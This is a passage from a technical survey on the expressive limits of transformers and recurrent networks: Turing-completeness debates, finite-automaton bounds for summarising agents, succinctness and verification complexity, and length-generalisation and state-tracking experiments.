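| One transformer with programs as prompts | fixed | log(n + t) | the whole text | t log t |
| Low precision, no summaries | log t | log log t | t + n | t + n |
| Low precision, with summaries | log s | log log s | s | t + n |

Without summaries, simulating a machine that runs for a billion steps and uses 1,000 cells requires a window of at least a billion tokens. Depth and width grow in proportion to log₂ t, which is about 30. With summaries, the window needs only a fixed multiple of 1,000 tokens, such as a few thousand, and the logarithm is of 1,000 instead, about 10.

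### Are transformers Turing-complete?

Many papers use constructions like these to claim that transformers are Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues object that most of the proofs concern scaling families, because the proofs assume that the window covers the whole input and everything the model has written, that precision grows, or both. By their definition, a class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, it contains a single system that computes the function on inputs of every length. Cui and colleagues' survey lists only two scaling-family constructions with constant precision, one of them Li and Wang's, and both need a growing window.

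Cui and colleagues compare this with a theorem that John Savage proved in 1972. If a Turing machine decides a language in time T(n), then for every n there is a circuit of size O(T(n)²) that decides it for inputs of length n. This doesn't make any single circuit universal. A family of circuits can even decide languages that no algorithm can, such as the strings of n 1s for which the n-th Turing machine halts, because for each length a trivial circuit gives the right answer. It therefore matters whether one rule produces all members of a family, as Li and Wang's formula for the positional encoding does.

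The blogger Hessameddin Akhlaghpour also rejects most of the published claims, but for other reasons. In the first version of *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, from April 2023, Akhlaghpour argued that a finite-state machine can simulate any transformer, but later withdrew the argument because the same weights can in principle process a text of any length, so a maximum window isn't part of the transformer itself. Akhlaghpour also accepts precision that grows without limit as long as it stays finite, and compares raising it to switching to a computer with more memory. In the October 2024 version, Akhlaghpour still objects to the proofs and models in many of the papers, finding that, of sixteen, five wrongly claim that their model is Turing-complete and eight change essential properties of the transformer. Cui and colleagues credit the post as their inspiration, but they mainly object to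 growing windows and precision, which Akhlaghpour now accepts.

Qiao and colleagues study transformers whose window may grow while everything else, including the rotary positional encoding, stays the same. At fixed precision, such a model fails on any task where repeating part of the input always changes the answer, such as adding up 1 + 1 + … + 1. The rotations of the encoding eventually repeat, and small attention weights round to zero, so some sums with different numbers of 1s get the same output. A chain of thought doesn't help. This is compatible with Li and Wang's theorem, which uses a positional encoding that changes as the window becomes longer.

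Unlimited precision doesn't entirely remove the problem. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token of an input of length n, other than the last, changes the final vector of a transformer with L layers by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L − 1)/n. This is because attention scores are bounded, so each token gets only about 1/n of the attention weight. If the chosen token's score must always exceed the others by a fixed margin, then on long enough inputs such a change no longer affects anything the model writes. This rules out arithmetic, and also parity, which a two-state automaton can recognise.

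The bound is weak at realistic lengths. For 32 layers, (ln n)^31/n falls below 1 only at about 10^68 tokens.

Without the margin, a transformer may distinguish two inputs by arbitrarily small differences. Qiao and colleagues prove that in this case the trained model has probability zero of computing arithmetic correctly for every length. They assume that training produces a continuous distribution over real-valued parameters and that only a limited number of chains of thought count as correct for each input. Weights that perform such computations can still exist. Brösamle and Eckstein cite a construction by Hongjian Jiang and colleagues in which one softmax transformer with fixed parameters simulates a Turing machine. Its precision grows in proportion to the running time, and the number of tokens it writes grows exponentially.

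Those who call transformers Turing-complete can reply that no real computer has unlimited memory either. A laptop has finitely many states, but we call its programming languages Turing-complete because the same program can run on a machine with more memory. This argument works well for constructions in which the model stays the same and only its storage grows, such as Li and Wang's window, the circular text that can get longer, or an external memory. It is weaker for Brösamle and Eckstein's transformers, which need more layers and new weights for larger computations, like a program that must be rewritten whenever its input gets longer. It fails for a summarising agent with a fixed window, because extra storage has no effect if the agent's procedure never reads it.

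## How large the equivalent automaton is and at what input length the limit matters

A summarising agent and the two-state automaton for parity both recognise only regular languages, but the agent has far more states. Whether its limit could matter in practice depends on how many states it has and how quickly a task uses them up.

### Counting the states of a current model

The largest commercial models now have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) gives the same figures for the version released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives one million. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026) reports that input, reasoning and output share a window of one million tokens in Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

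Suppose the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens. Each token takes log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits to store, so a window of 1,000,000 tokens holds about 17.6 million bits, or 2.2 megabytes. The window can have 200,000^1,000,000 ≈ 2^(17.6 million) different contents, a number with 5,301,030 digits. If only the window carries information from one step to the next, the system is equivalent to a DFA with at most about that many states. The size of the vocabulary matters little, since doubling it adds only one bit per token.

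The vectors that a transformer caches don't raise this number, because the tokens in the window determine all of them. They take up more than 500 gigabytes for a full window, at the half megabyte per token in the earlier example, but they add no states. An exception would be a program that drops old tokens but keeps vectors it computed while those tokens were present.

Cui and colleagues note that the bound on the number of states grows exponentially with the work space needed to simulate the system. They suggest that this offers another perspective on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which larger models predict text better. The connection to model size is weak, because their simulation erases its scratch space after every run of the model. A larger model with the same window and vocabulary therefore has no more possible states, though it may be able to compute more complicated transitions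 between them. A longer window or a longer summary does add states.

The bound is also just an upper limit. For example, a model that writes "even" or "odd" after each symbol uses two states, whatever its window size.

### Which tasks exhaust the memory

A system that reads its input once must be in different states after distinguishable prefixes. If a task has more such prefixes than the system has states, the system gets some string wrong. The table compares a window of a million tokens with a recurrent network whose state is 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers, or 16,000 bits of memory by the 2^(kD) bound. The last two columns give the approximate size at which an error becomes unavoidable.

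| Task | Prefixes to tell apart | Window, 17.6 million bits | Recurrent state, 16,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 2 | never | never |
| a^n b^n | n + 1 | n = 2^(17.6 million) | n = 2^16,000 |
| brackets of two kinds, nested d deep | 2^d | d = 17.6 million | d = 16,000 |
| x#x, where x has m bits | 2^m | m = 17.6 million | m = 16,000 |
| x#x, where x has m arbitrary tokens | 200,000^m | m = 1 million | m = 909 |

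The limit has no practical effect on counting. A machine that had read a billion symbols per second since the Big Bang would have seen fewer than 10^27 of them, and an 89-bit counter could hold the total. Even the recurrent network has enough memory to store a number more than 4,800 digits long. Trained models do miscount, but at lengths far too short for a shortage of states to be the cause.

Comparing two texts uses up memory much faster, because each additional bit of x doubles the number of prefixes. With one bit per token, the window reaches its limit on an input of about 35 million tokens. Reading that input once would cost about $350 at the $10 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.1. If x can be any sequence of tokens, the limit is a million tokens per text, so two long documents are enough to reach it.

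The recurrent network reaches the same limit at 909 tokens, a page or two of text. Ordinary prose is more predictable than random tokens, so a network that encoded it efficiently could compare longer passages. The recurrent network's state would need about 1.1 million sixteen-bit numbers to hold as much as the million-token window.

### Errors that come early and errors that are rare

A summarising system can fail on inputs much shorter than the length at which it must fail according to the table, because its memory is smallest just after it writes a summary. In Cui and colleagues' basic version, a summary is one token, so only 17.6 bits remain.

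Suppose the window holds 1,000,000 tokens and the system must decide whether x and y match in inputs x#y, where x and y have 500,008 bits each. The first summary replaces 999,999 tokens, which are all of x, the # and all but the last 18 bits of y. If the earlier bits match, the answer depends on the last 18, so the summary has to record the last 18 bits of x. These have 2^18 = 262,144 possible values, but the summary is a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000. The system must therefore fail on some input of 1,000,017 tokens, only 17 more than the window holds.

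The most information a summary can carry grows in proportion to its length. A 10,000-token summary can carry at most 176,000 bits, however large the context window is. A readable summary carries far fewer, since most token sequences are not readable text.

An unavoidable error may also be too rare to notice. To compare two long binary strings x and y, a machine can pick a random number r and keep a running fingerprint h of x. It starts with h = 1 and replaces h with h·r + b for each bit b, keeping only the remainder modulo the prime 2^61 − 1. It then does the same for y and compares the results. The probability that two different strings of 17.6 million bits get the same fingerprint is less than one in 100 billion, and the machine stores only three 61-bit numbers. This doesn't contradict Rabin's theorem on isolated cut-points, because the guarantee weakens as the strings get longer and disappears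 at around 2^61 bits, which is longer than any input anyone will use.

A fingerprint does not help if the system must later repeat x or report its j-th bit. If x is a random string and the memory has half as many bits as x, a standard result in information theory implies that the system answers incorrectly for at least 11 per cent of the positions on average. For an agent with a fixed window, the limit therefore matters most when later questions may concern any detail of a long history. Counting and comparison need much less memory, at least if the agent carries out the right procedure exactly.

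### Every computer is finite

One can object that none of this is specific to neural networks. A laptop is a finite automaton too, and once we fix a maximum input length, every language is regular, so the theorem rules out nothing. Rabin and Scott's 1959 work started from a related idea, that the Turing machine is too general a model of actual computers because nobody can say in advance how much tape a calculation will need.

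The objection is sound for a^n b^n. A memory of 16,000 bits is enough to recognise the language at any length that will ever occur, so calling a system with that much memory "limited to regular languages" gives the wrong idea of what it can count.

When input length is bounded, a finite automaton always exists, but the theory still determines how large it must be. Automaticity, the number of states a DFA needs to be correct up to length n, stays at 2 for parity and grows in proportion to n for a^n b^n. For x#x with binary x, a DFA that is correct up to length 201 needs a different state for each x of 100 bits, which is more than 10^30 states. The set of these strings up to this length is finite and therefore regular, but its automaton is too large to write out as a table.

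The objection is also incomplete because two finite machines can need very different amounts of working memory for the same task. To compare two ten-gigabyte files, a laptop needs to store only two positions of 34 bits each, because it can go back to the files on its disk. A machine that reads the files once, one after the other, and must never make a mistake needs 80 billion bits. The summarising agent is in the second situation.

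Cui and colleagues ask theorists to go beyond Turing-completeness and state what a model can do with an explicit resource budget, and whether it can learn the solution. They argue that even if a function is computable, a model may not learn the method or use it reliably. The same advice applies to negative results. Knowing that a system recognises only regular languages is of little use to an engineer without the number of states in the system and the number of distinguishable prefixes in the task.

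### Transformers that are much smaller than their automata

Machines that recognise the same language can also differ greatly in size, and a transformer that attends to its whole input can be much smaller than its equivalents. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin define a machine's size as the number of bits in its shortest description. They study transformers with hard attention, which recognise only star-free languages. For some of these languages, every equivalent recurrent network is exponentially larger than the transformer, and every equivalent finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger. This means that as a parameter n grows, the transformer's size grows like a power of n while the automaton's grows at least like 2^(2^n).

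The proof uses counters. In a simple version, a transformer accepts only the string 0000#0001#0010#…#1111#, which counts from 0 to 15. At each #, four attention steps collect the four bits to its left, one bit per step. Another head at each # attends to the previous #, and the network checks that the new block is one more than the old one. With N bits instead of four, the network grows only polynomially in N, while the string has 2^N blocks. For N = 20, the string is 22,020,096 symbols long.

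A DFA for this language must have more states than the language's shortest string has symbols, which for N = 20 means more than 22 million states. If the DFA visited a state twice while reading that string, it would also accept the string left after removing the symbols read between the two visits, but the language contains no shorter string.

To get from exponential to doubly exponential, the transformer uses the N-bit counter as an address. The text now consists of rows of 2^N cells, addressed 0 to 2^N − 1. Each cell holds one binary digit, so a row spells out a 2^N-digit number, and each row's number must be one more than the previous row's. The following table shows how the row for 3 becomes the row for 4 when N = 2. The ones digit is at address 00, and each cell also records whether a carry enters it.

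| Address | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in the row for 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry entering the cell in the next row | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit in the row for 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The transformer checks every cell with two lookups. At address 10 in the new row, one head attends to the most recent earlier cell with the same address, where the old digit is 0. Another head attends to the neighbouring cell at address 01, where the old digit was 1 and a carry entered. That cell must therefore have passed a carry to address 10, so the new digit there must be 1. Both lookups work the same way for rows of any length.

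For N = 5, a row has 32 cells, and there are 2^32 rows, one for each 32-bit number. If each cell consists of an address, a carry, a digit and a #, the shortest accepted string has 2^40 symbols, about 1.1 trillion, and every equivalent DFA has more than a trillion states. For N = 10, the number of rows alone has 309 digits.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this in a more general form. In their version, each cell holds a tile with numbered edges, and the transformer checks that touching edges match within a row and between rows. Peter van Emde Boas had shown how to translate the run of a Turing machine into such a tiling, with one row for each moment of the run. Bergsträßer and colleagues apply this translation to a Turing machine that counts through all binary numbers with 2^n digits.

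A recurrent network that reads the text once can't look back at the cell above, so it has to store the whole previous row, which takes 2^N bits. Every equivalent DFA has at least 2^(2^N) states, so kD must be at least 2^N. Storing more digits in fewer numbers doesn't get around this bound, because the definition of size counts every bit of precision. The same bound holds for state-space models.

The full counter soon becomes too long for any real context window, taking more than seven million symbols even for N = 4. But lookup by address gives an advantage at realistic lengths too. Consider a text with only two rows and 14-bit addresses, where the task is to check that the rows' digits agree. Without carries, each row has 16,384 cells of 16 symbols, so both rows take 524,288 tokens and fit in a current window. A transformer can check them with a head that matches 14 address bits. A recurrent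 network must store 16,384 bits, slightly more than 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold.

The automaton equivalent to a transformer of this kind is at most doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the numbers in the transformer's computation need at most polynomially many bits. Each layer therefore produces at most exponentially many different vectors, and a formula of linear temporal logic can refer to each of them separately. This formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer, whereas an earlier translation by Yang and colleagues gave a doubly exponential bound. Converting the formula to an automaton can cause another exponential increase in size.

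The advantage doesn't hold for every language. Any such formula has an equivalent transformer of polynomial size, but the best known translation from a star-free automaton can produce a transformer exponentially larger than the automaton. Parity has a two-state automaton but no equivalent transformer of this kind. It is also open whether transformers with softmax attention are as succinct at fixed precision. Whether training finds such compact solutions is open too, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

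### Checking what a model accepts

Since a fixed-precision system has an equivalent automaton, an algorithm can answer questions about all of its inputs at once. The most basic question is emptiness, or whether the model accepts any string. For a DFA, the algorithm follows transitions from the start state and looks for an accepting state, which takes time proportional to the number of transitions. An algorithm can also decide in polynomial time whether two DFAs recognise the same language.

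Nobody can write out the automaton for a recurrent network or a summarising system, but it can be searched without being written out. A nondeterministic machine can guess the input token by token and simulate the system, remembering only the current state and the number of steps so far. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic machine can do the same with the square of that memory. For 17.6 million bits, the square is roughly 40 terabytes if the machine stores one state for each level of the recursion. A data centre has that much storage, but the search could take more than 2^(17.6 million) steps.

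For a transformer that attends to its whole input, even the memory needed to decide emptiness can be infeasible. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness for their transformers is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that a Turing machine can decide it using memory exponential in the length of the transformer's description, and that every other problem solvable with exponential memory reduces to it in polynomial time.

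The emptiness problem, deciding whether a transformer accepts any string at all, is in EXPSPACE because the transformer can be translated into a temporal formula that is at most exponentially longer, and testing whether such a formula is ever true takes space polynomial in its length. The proof of hardness starts from the problem of whether a given set of tiles can fill a rectangle 2^N tiles wide and of any height, which is EXPSPACE-complete. From the set of tiles one can quickly build a small transformer that accepts exactly the strings describing correct tilings. This transformer accepts some string if and only if a tiling exists, so an efficient test for emptiness would also solve the tiling problem efficiently.

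This hardness doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. Stearns, Hartmanis and Lewis proved in 1965 that exponential space solves problems that polynomial space cannot, so no algorithm decides emptiness for these transformers in polynomial space or polynomial time. Testing whether two transformers recognise the same language is also EXPSPACE-complete. Proving that a compressed copy of a model gives the same answer as the original on every input would therefore be just as hard.

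Emptiness is easier to check for transformers in which every head attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost. These transformers translate into formulas of past logic. Testing whether such a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, so emptiness for these transformers is solvable in nondeterministic exponential time. This bound may not carry over to softmax models without positional encodings, which also correspond to past logic, because their translation into formulas may have a different size.

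Decidability depends on fixed precision. Marco Sälzer and colleagues showed in 2026 that if precision is finite but can grow without limit, no algorithm can decide such questions for all softmax transformers, even without positional encodings.

EXPSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and the hard examples are transformers that encode enormous counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such counters, and they challenge researchers to apply automated verification to the rest. Verification tools for feed-forward networks have improved substantially over the past decade, but they still mostly can't handle transformers.

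## Experiments with trained models on longer strings

The theorems concern what a network can do with the best possible weights. Training on a limited number of strings may not find those weights. Researchers therefore train networks on short strings of a language and test them on longer ones.

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, 2023) helped make this design standard. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the machine needed to recognise them, from finite automata through automata with a stack to Turing machines. In the paper's experiments, a task's rank largely predicted which networks could handle longer inputs. LSTMs solved regular and counting tasks, and only networks with an added stack or tape solved the harder ones. Transformers fit this ranking badly because they fail on parity, which is at the lowest level, so later experiments divide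 the regular languages into finer classes.

A network can fail on long strings for three reasons:

- The language is outside the class that the architecture can recognise, so no weights are right at every length.
- Suitable weights exist, but training did not find them.
- The network follows the right procedure, but the string is longer than its position encoding or number format can handle.

An error rate alone doesn't show why a model fails on longer strings. If some runs succeed and others fail, the architecture can do the task at those lengths, and the failures come from training. If accuracy is perfect up to some length and then drops, the position encoding or the arithmetic is a more likely cause, especially if changing one of them changes the length at which the drop occurs.

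### Twelve languages and strings of up to 500 symbols

Li and Cotterell used this design in 2025 to test their theorem that fixed-precision transformers recognise exactly the languages of past logic. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 41 to 500, with 512 strings per length. The transformer had five layers, 32-bit numbers, strict masking and no positional encoding, as in the theorem. They also trained an LSTM with vectors of 256 numbers for comparison. They ran each network 15 times per language, using five random seeds and three learning rates, and counted a language as recognised if at least one run reached 100 per cent accuracy. Many of the strings outside the language were near misses, such as strings missing a single a or b for a^n b^n.

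The table gives the best accuracy in per cent, with the mean over all runs in brackets. The letters x and y are additional symbols in the alphabet.

| Language | In past logic | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| first symbol is b | yes | 100 (99.4) | 100 (100) |
| contains an a | yes | 100 (88.8) | 100 (93.0) |
| an a and later a b | yes | 100 (98.3) | 100 (99.7) |
| no x before the first a, no y after it | yes | 100 (97.3) | 100 (100) |
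| a two-stage version of that rule | yes | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| no x before the last a, no y after it | no | 90.0 (71.1) | 100 (100) |
| last symbol is b | no | 64.8 (57.3) | 100 (100) |
| an a directly followed by a b | no | 62.1 (57.9) | 100 (100) |
| (ab)^* | no | 87.7 (71.5) | 100 (88.8) |
| brackets nested at most two deep | no | 83.4 (64.2) | 100 (99.3) |
| parity | no | 52.1 (50.6) | 100 (100) |
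| a^n b^n | no | 83.3 (53.6) | 100 (86.9) |

The transformers reached 100 per cent on all five languages in past logic and on none of the others. The rules about the first a and the last a are mirror images, yet the transformers learned only the one about the first. They did no better than guessing on parity. The LSTM's scores show that the training data were sufficient to learn all of these languages.

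Li and Cotterell also trained transformers to generate strings, counting a token as correct if the language allowed it at that point. The best model reached 100 per cent on the rule about the first a and 98.3 per cent on the rule about the last a. If errors were independent, a model with 98.3 per cent accuracy would generate 100 tokens without a mistake only about 18 per cent of the time. They then tried to read the automaton's current state from the model's internal vectors. A linear classifier could separate the states for the rule about the first a, but even a nonlinear one made errors for the rule about the last a.

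The results match the theorem in all twelve cases, but the theorem doesn't fully explain them. Its proof relies on attention weights rounding to zero, which doesn't happen in 32-bit arithmetic at 500 symbols. Also, any language has finitely many strings of up to 500 symbols, and past logic can define every finite set, so weights that pass the test exist for all twelve languages, though perhaps only in an enormous network. The experiment therefore shows that training on short strings led only to rules that past logic can express. David Chiang and Peter Cholak have designed a transformer that recognizes parity using special positional encodings, but Li and Cotterell point out that fixed precision can't always represent the encodings and that standard training doesn't find the solution.

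### Why an LSTM can score 100 per cent on a^n b^n

The LSTM's perfect score on a^n b^n is consistent with the theorem that a fixed-precision LSTM recognises only regular languages, because the network recognises a regular language that agrees with a^n b^n on every test string. Its state consists of two vectors of 256 numbers at 32 bits each, or 16,384 bits, so it is a finite automaton and must misclassify some string. But the longest test strings have 250 a's and 250 b's, and a DFA that is correct up to that length needs only about 500 states, which nine bits can encode.

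Many runs failed within 500 symbols, which is why the mean was only 86.9 per cent. The failed runs had the same architecture as the perfect runs and differed only in seed and learning rate, so training caused the failures. The same is true of (ab)^*, where the LSTM's mean was 88.8 per cent, although a DFA needs only two states and a rejecting state.

Even "contains an a" was hard to learn reliably. The positive examples had exactly one a, which the network had to find among up to 499 other symbols. Suppose an attention head's score for an a is 5 higher than its score for any other symbol. In a string of 40 symbols, the single a receives 79 per cent of the attention weight, because e^5 is about 148 and 148/(148 + 39) = 0.79. In a string of 500 symbols it receives 23 per cent. If the later layers detect an a only when its weight is at least one half, the network classifies every training string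 correctly but misses the a in the long ones. A slightly larger gap in the scores would fix this, but the network can fit the short strings without it.

### How long the training strings have to be

Training on long enough strings rules out such solutions, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* gives a sufficient length for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. The proof uses a single automaton to follow both the trained network and one that always gives the right answer. The automaton enters a special state as soon as their outputs differ. Like the automata of past logic, it never returns to a state after leaving it.

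Let C be the largest number of state changes on any path through the automaton. If the networks disagree on some string, we can delete every symbol that left the automaton's state unchanged. The shortened string has at most C symbols and leads to the same state, so the networks disagree on it too. Two networks that agree on all strings of up to C symbols therefore agree on all strings.

In practice, training uses only a sample of N strings of length K. The paper proves an upper bound on the trained network's error rate on longer strings, proportional to 1/(N · a(K)). Here a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with success probability 1/s, where s is the alphabet size. This formula for a(K) assumes a worst case, in which only one symbol moves the automaton forward in each state.

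With s = 2 and C = 10, a(K) is 1/1,024 at K = 10, where every symbol has to be the right one, and 0.59 at K = 20. Doubling the length of the strings therefore cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600, and the total number of training tokens by about 300. Lengthening the strings further gains little, since a(K) can't exceed 1.

One of the experiments used the strings that contain every letter of a k-letter alphabet. With 15 letters, only about one in 335,000 random strings of length 15 contains them all, so a few hundred such strings would almost certainly include no positive example. It takes about 50 random symbols on average to see every letter.

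The researchers trained 32-bit transformers on this and two other families of tasks, with ten seeds per setting, and tested them on 2,000 strings five times as long as the training strings. The transformers needed far fewer training strings when the strings were longer. Tasks that require a larger network also required more and longer training strings, but the size of the trained network mattered little.

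An engineer can't use the bounds to decide how long a real model's training strings should be. Any bound on C must grow at least in proportion to the number of values the number format allows, which is about four billion for 32 bits. The theory also assumes an idealised form of learning, such as drawing weights at random until they fit the training data. The experiments used ordinary training, but the analysis included only runs that classified every training string correctly.

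### Tracking variables through long texts

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) introduces StateBench, whose task is closer to reading code, and so to what language models do for their users, than recognising strings of a's and b's is. The model reads a list of assignments to variables and has to give their final values. The four levels of difficulty correspond to classes of regular languages.

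| Level | Kind of assignment | Example | Class of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | a variable never changes its value | let x = 4 | past logic |
| aperiodic | a new value replaces the old one | x = 4, later x = 2 | star-free |
| soluble | the new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 | star-free with modular counting |
| general finite | variables take each other's values | swap x and y | all regular languages |

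Every problem has between 2 and 16 variables and between 8 and 64,000 assignments. The three easier versions come from the hardest by replacing each swap with a simpler assignment, so all four versions have the same number of variables and have assignments in the same positions.

If values run from 0 to 99, the task requires only 113 bits of memory to store sixteen variables and a spare one for swapping, however many assignments there are. A shortage of states therefore can't explain any failure on this benchmark.

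The first set of models had 275 million parameters each and were trained on 8 to 256 assignments. Transformers learned the two easiest levels at these lengths but did not generalise perfectly on any level. Without positional encoding, their accuracy fell as soon as the test problems were longer than the training problems. With rotary encoding, their accuracy held until the problems were about ten times the training length. On general finite problems, transformers did not fully learn the task even at the training lengths.

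The failure on r-trivial problems can't be due to the class of languages, since transformers can recognise everything in past logic. The failure also contrasts with Li and Cotterell's perfect scores. Their languages needed only a few states, and they used a strict mask, which makes a transformer more powerful than the standard mask in StateBench's models does. No experiment has separated the effects of these two differences. The delayed drop with rotary encoding is what one would expect if the encoding becomes unreliable at long distances. Confirming this would require varying the encoding's frequencies or the precision and checking whether the drop moves.

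Gated DeltaNet, the linear recurrent network described earlier, generalised perfectly to 64,000 assignments on the three easier levels. On general finite problems, the version with negative eigenvalues worked on strings up to about ten times the training length, while the version without them failed immediately. In theory, the version with negative eigenvalues can solve every such problem at fixed precision, so its eventual failure comes from training or accumulated errors. Hybrids of Gated DeltaNet and attention behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

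Networks without negative eigenvalues surprisingly succeeded on soluble problems. Grazzi and colleagues proved that such networks can't track parity, but their proof assumes exact multiplication, and StateBench shows that rounding can get around this limit. For example, an update might replace a state (u, v) by (0.36u + 0.48v, 0.48u + 0.64v), with the network rounding each product to two decimal places.

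| State (u, v) | 0.36u | 0.48v | New u | 0.48u | 0.64v | New v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.15) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| (0.11, 0.16) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The state alternates between two values, so it records whether the number of updates is odd or even. With exact arithmetic, the second update would change nothing, because the first would already have removed everything the update can remove. Nowak and colleagues' argument that rounding preserves order doesn't apply, since it concerns one number at a time, and here one number rises while the other falls. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it is unknown whether the trained networks rely on rounding in this way.

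**Models trained on general text.** The second set of models had not been trained on the task. It included two open seven-billion-parameter models, the transformer Olmo 3 and a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet. Both did well on r-trivial problems, reached only about 90 per cent accuracy on aperiodic ones, and scored at chance on general finite ones at every length. Each problem came in six wordings, such as code, spreadsheet cells or people moving between rooms. Small models were almost perfect on r-trivial problems in one wording and close to chance in another. The wording doesn't change the automaton that solves the problem, so these differences must come from training.

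The third group was four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They did well on the two easier levels, but on soluble and general finite problems their accuracy fell to almost zero as the text grew from 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

These models can write before they answer, so they could write down the current values after each assignment, like the model that keeps a running answer for parity. They would have to do this without error through thousands of assignments.

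*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measures a problem's sensitivity as the share of steps where changing a value could alter the result. Median sensitivity is 0.08 for the two easier levels and about 0.75 for the two harder ones. The sensitivities of code samples from CruxEval, a test of how well models understand Python, cluster at both extremes, so a good part of ordinary code resembles the harder levels.

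### One long answer or many short steps

An agent can do part of the state tracking by keeping the state outside the model. Qiao and colleagues, whose theorems separate a single transformer from an agent with external memory, tested this with three open models (Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air) on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators.

In one condition the model had to give the answer in a single response. In the other, an agent repeated a cycle in which the model chose the next operator to evaluate, a program fetched it and its two numbers, the model computed the result, and the program put the result back into the expression. The program did no arithmetic and gave no feedback.

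On expressions with 30 operators, the agent beat the single response by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. Across all lengths, the agent raised GLM's accuracy from 72.9 to 83.4 per cent and reduced its mathematical errors from 341 to 126, but invalid or cut-off outputs rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single response, or did worse.

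Each step can also introduce a mistake. An expression with 30 operators takes 60 calls to the model, and if each call succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the whole calculation would succeed only 55 per cent of the time.

The experiment barely tests the theorems, which concern inputs of unlimited length. An expression with 30 operators has only 61 numbers and signs, apart from brackets, and fits easily into any window. The output limits also differed, with at most 1,024 tokens for a single response and 512 for each of the agent's 60 calls, or 30,720 in total. The gap therefore reflects how reliably these models calculate in one response or in many, and the errors in the single response are failures to carry out a method that the model could in principle follow.

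### Extracting automata from trained networks

If a recurrent network has learned a regular language, it should be possible to recover the automaton from its internal states. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, do this in three steps:

1. They run the network on a few hundred short strings and build a tree with one state for each prefix. Each state records the network's vector after that prefix and whether the network accepts it.
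2. They merge two states if the network accepts both prefixes or neither, and if the two vectors point in almost the same direction.
3. They reduce the result to the smallest equivalent DFA.

The tree alone covers only the strings in the sample, but merging creates loops, which extend it to strings of any length. For (ab)^*, a well-trained network is in nearly the same state after the empty string, ab and abab. Merging these prefixes turns the branch abab… into a loop of two states. The method works because the state coordinates of a trained simple recurrent network tend to settle close to 1 or −1, so the state behaves like a list of bits.

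They tested the method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages over two letters whose smallest DFAs have at most four states. They trained simple recurrent networks with 100 units on 100,000 strings of length 100, and all the networks recognised their languages perfectly on longer strings. Using 300 strings of length 10, the method found the correct DFA for six of the languages in all five trials. For the seventh, b^*a^*b^*a^*, it did so in three of the five, with a mean accuracy of 99.6 per cent. A simpler method that clusters similar vectors reached 57 per cent on that language.

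The extracted DFA depends on how similar two vectors must be before the method merges them. With a loose threshold, the DFA for (ab)^* accepted only the empty string. Continuing to train the network after it had stopped making errors also helped. A network trained for 20 epochs, or passes through its data, gave the correct DFA from fewer strings than one trained for two, probably because further training pulls vectors that represent the same state closer together.

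Extraction doesn't prove that the automaton and the network agree on every string. Merrill and Tsilivis compared them on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, and the two could differ on longer strings. They leave larger alphabets and automata to future work. For LSTMs, they suggest extracting an automaton with counters, since a DFA would only approximate a network that counts.

Larger automata are harder to find inside a network. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, some of which need 14 states, with 1,000 strings for each. They trained classifiers to predict the state of the smallest DFA from the network's vector. Accuracy was often modest and fell as the number of states grew, and nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones. Accuracy rose to 90 per cent once they merged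 a few of the DFA's states. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, the first two states to merge were both ones in which the automaton reads a run of the letters a to d, but at different places in the address.

Those two states are separate in the smallest DFA because some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. A network that really treated them as one would misclassify some string, even if it scored well on the test strings.
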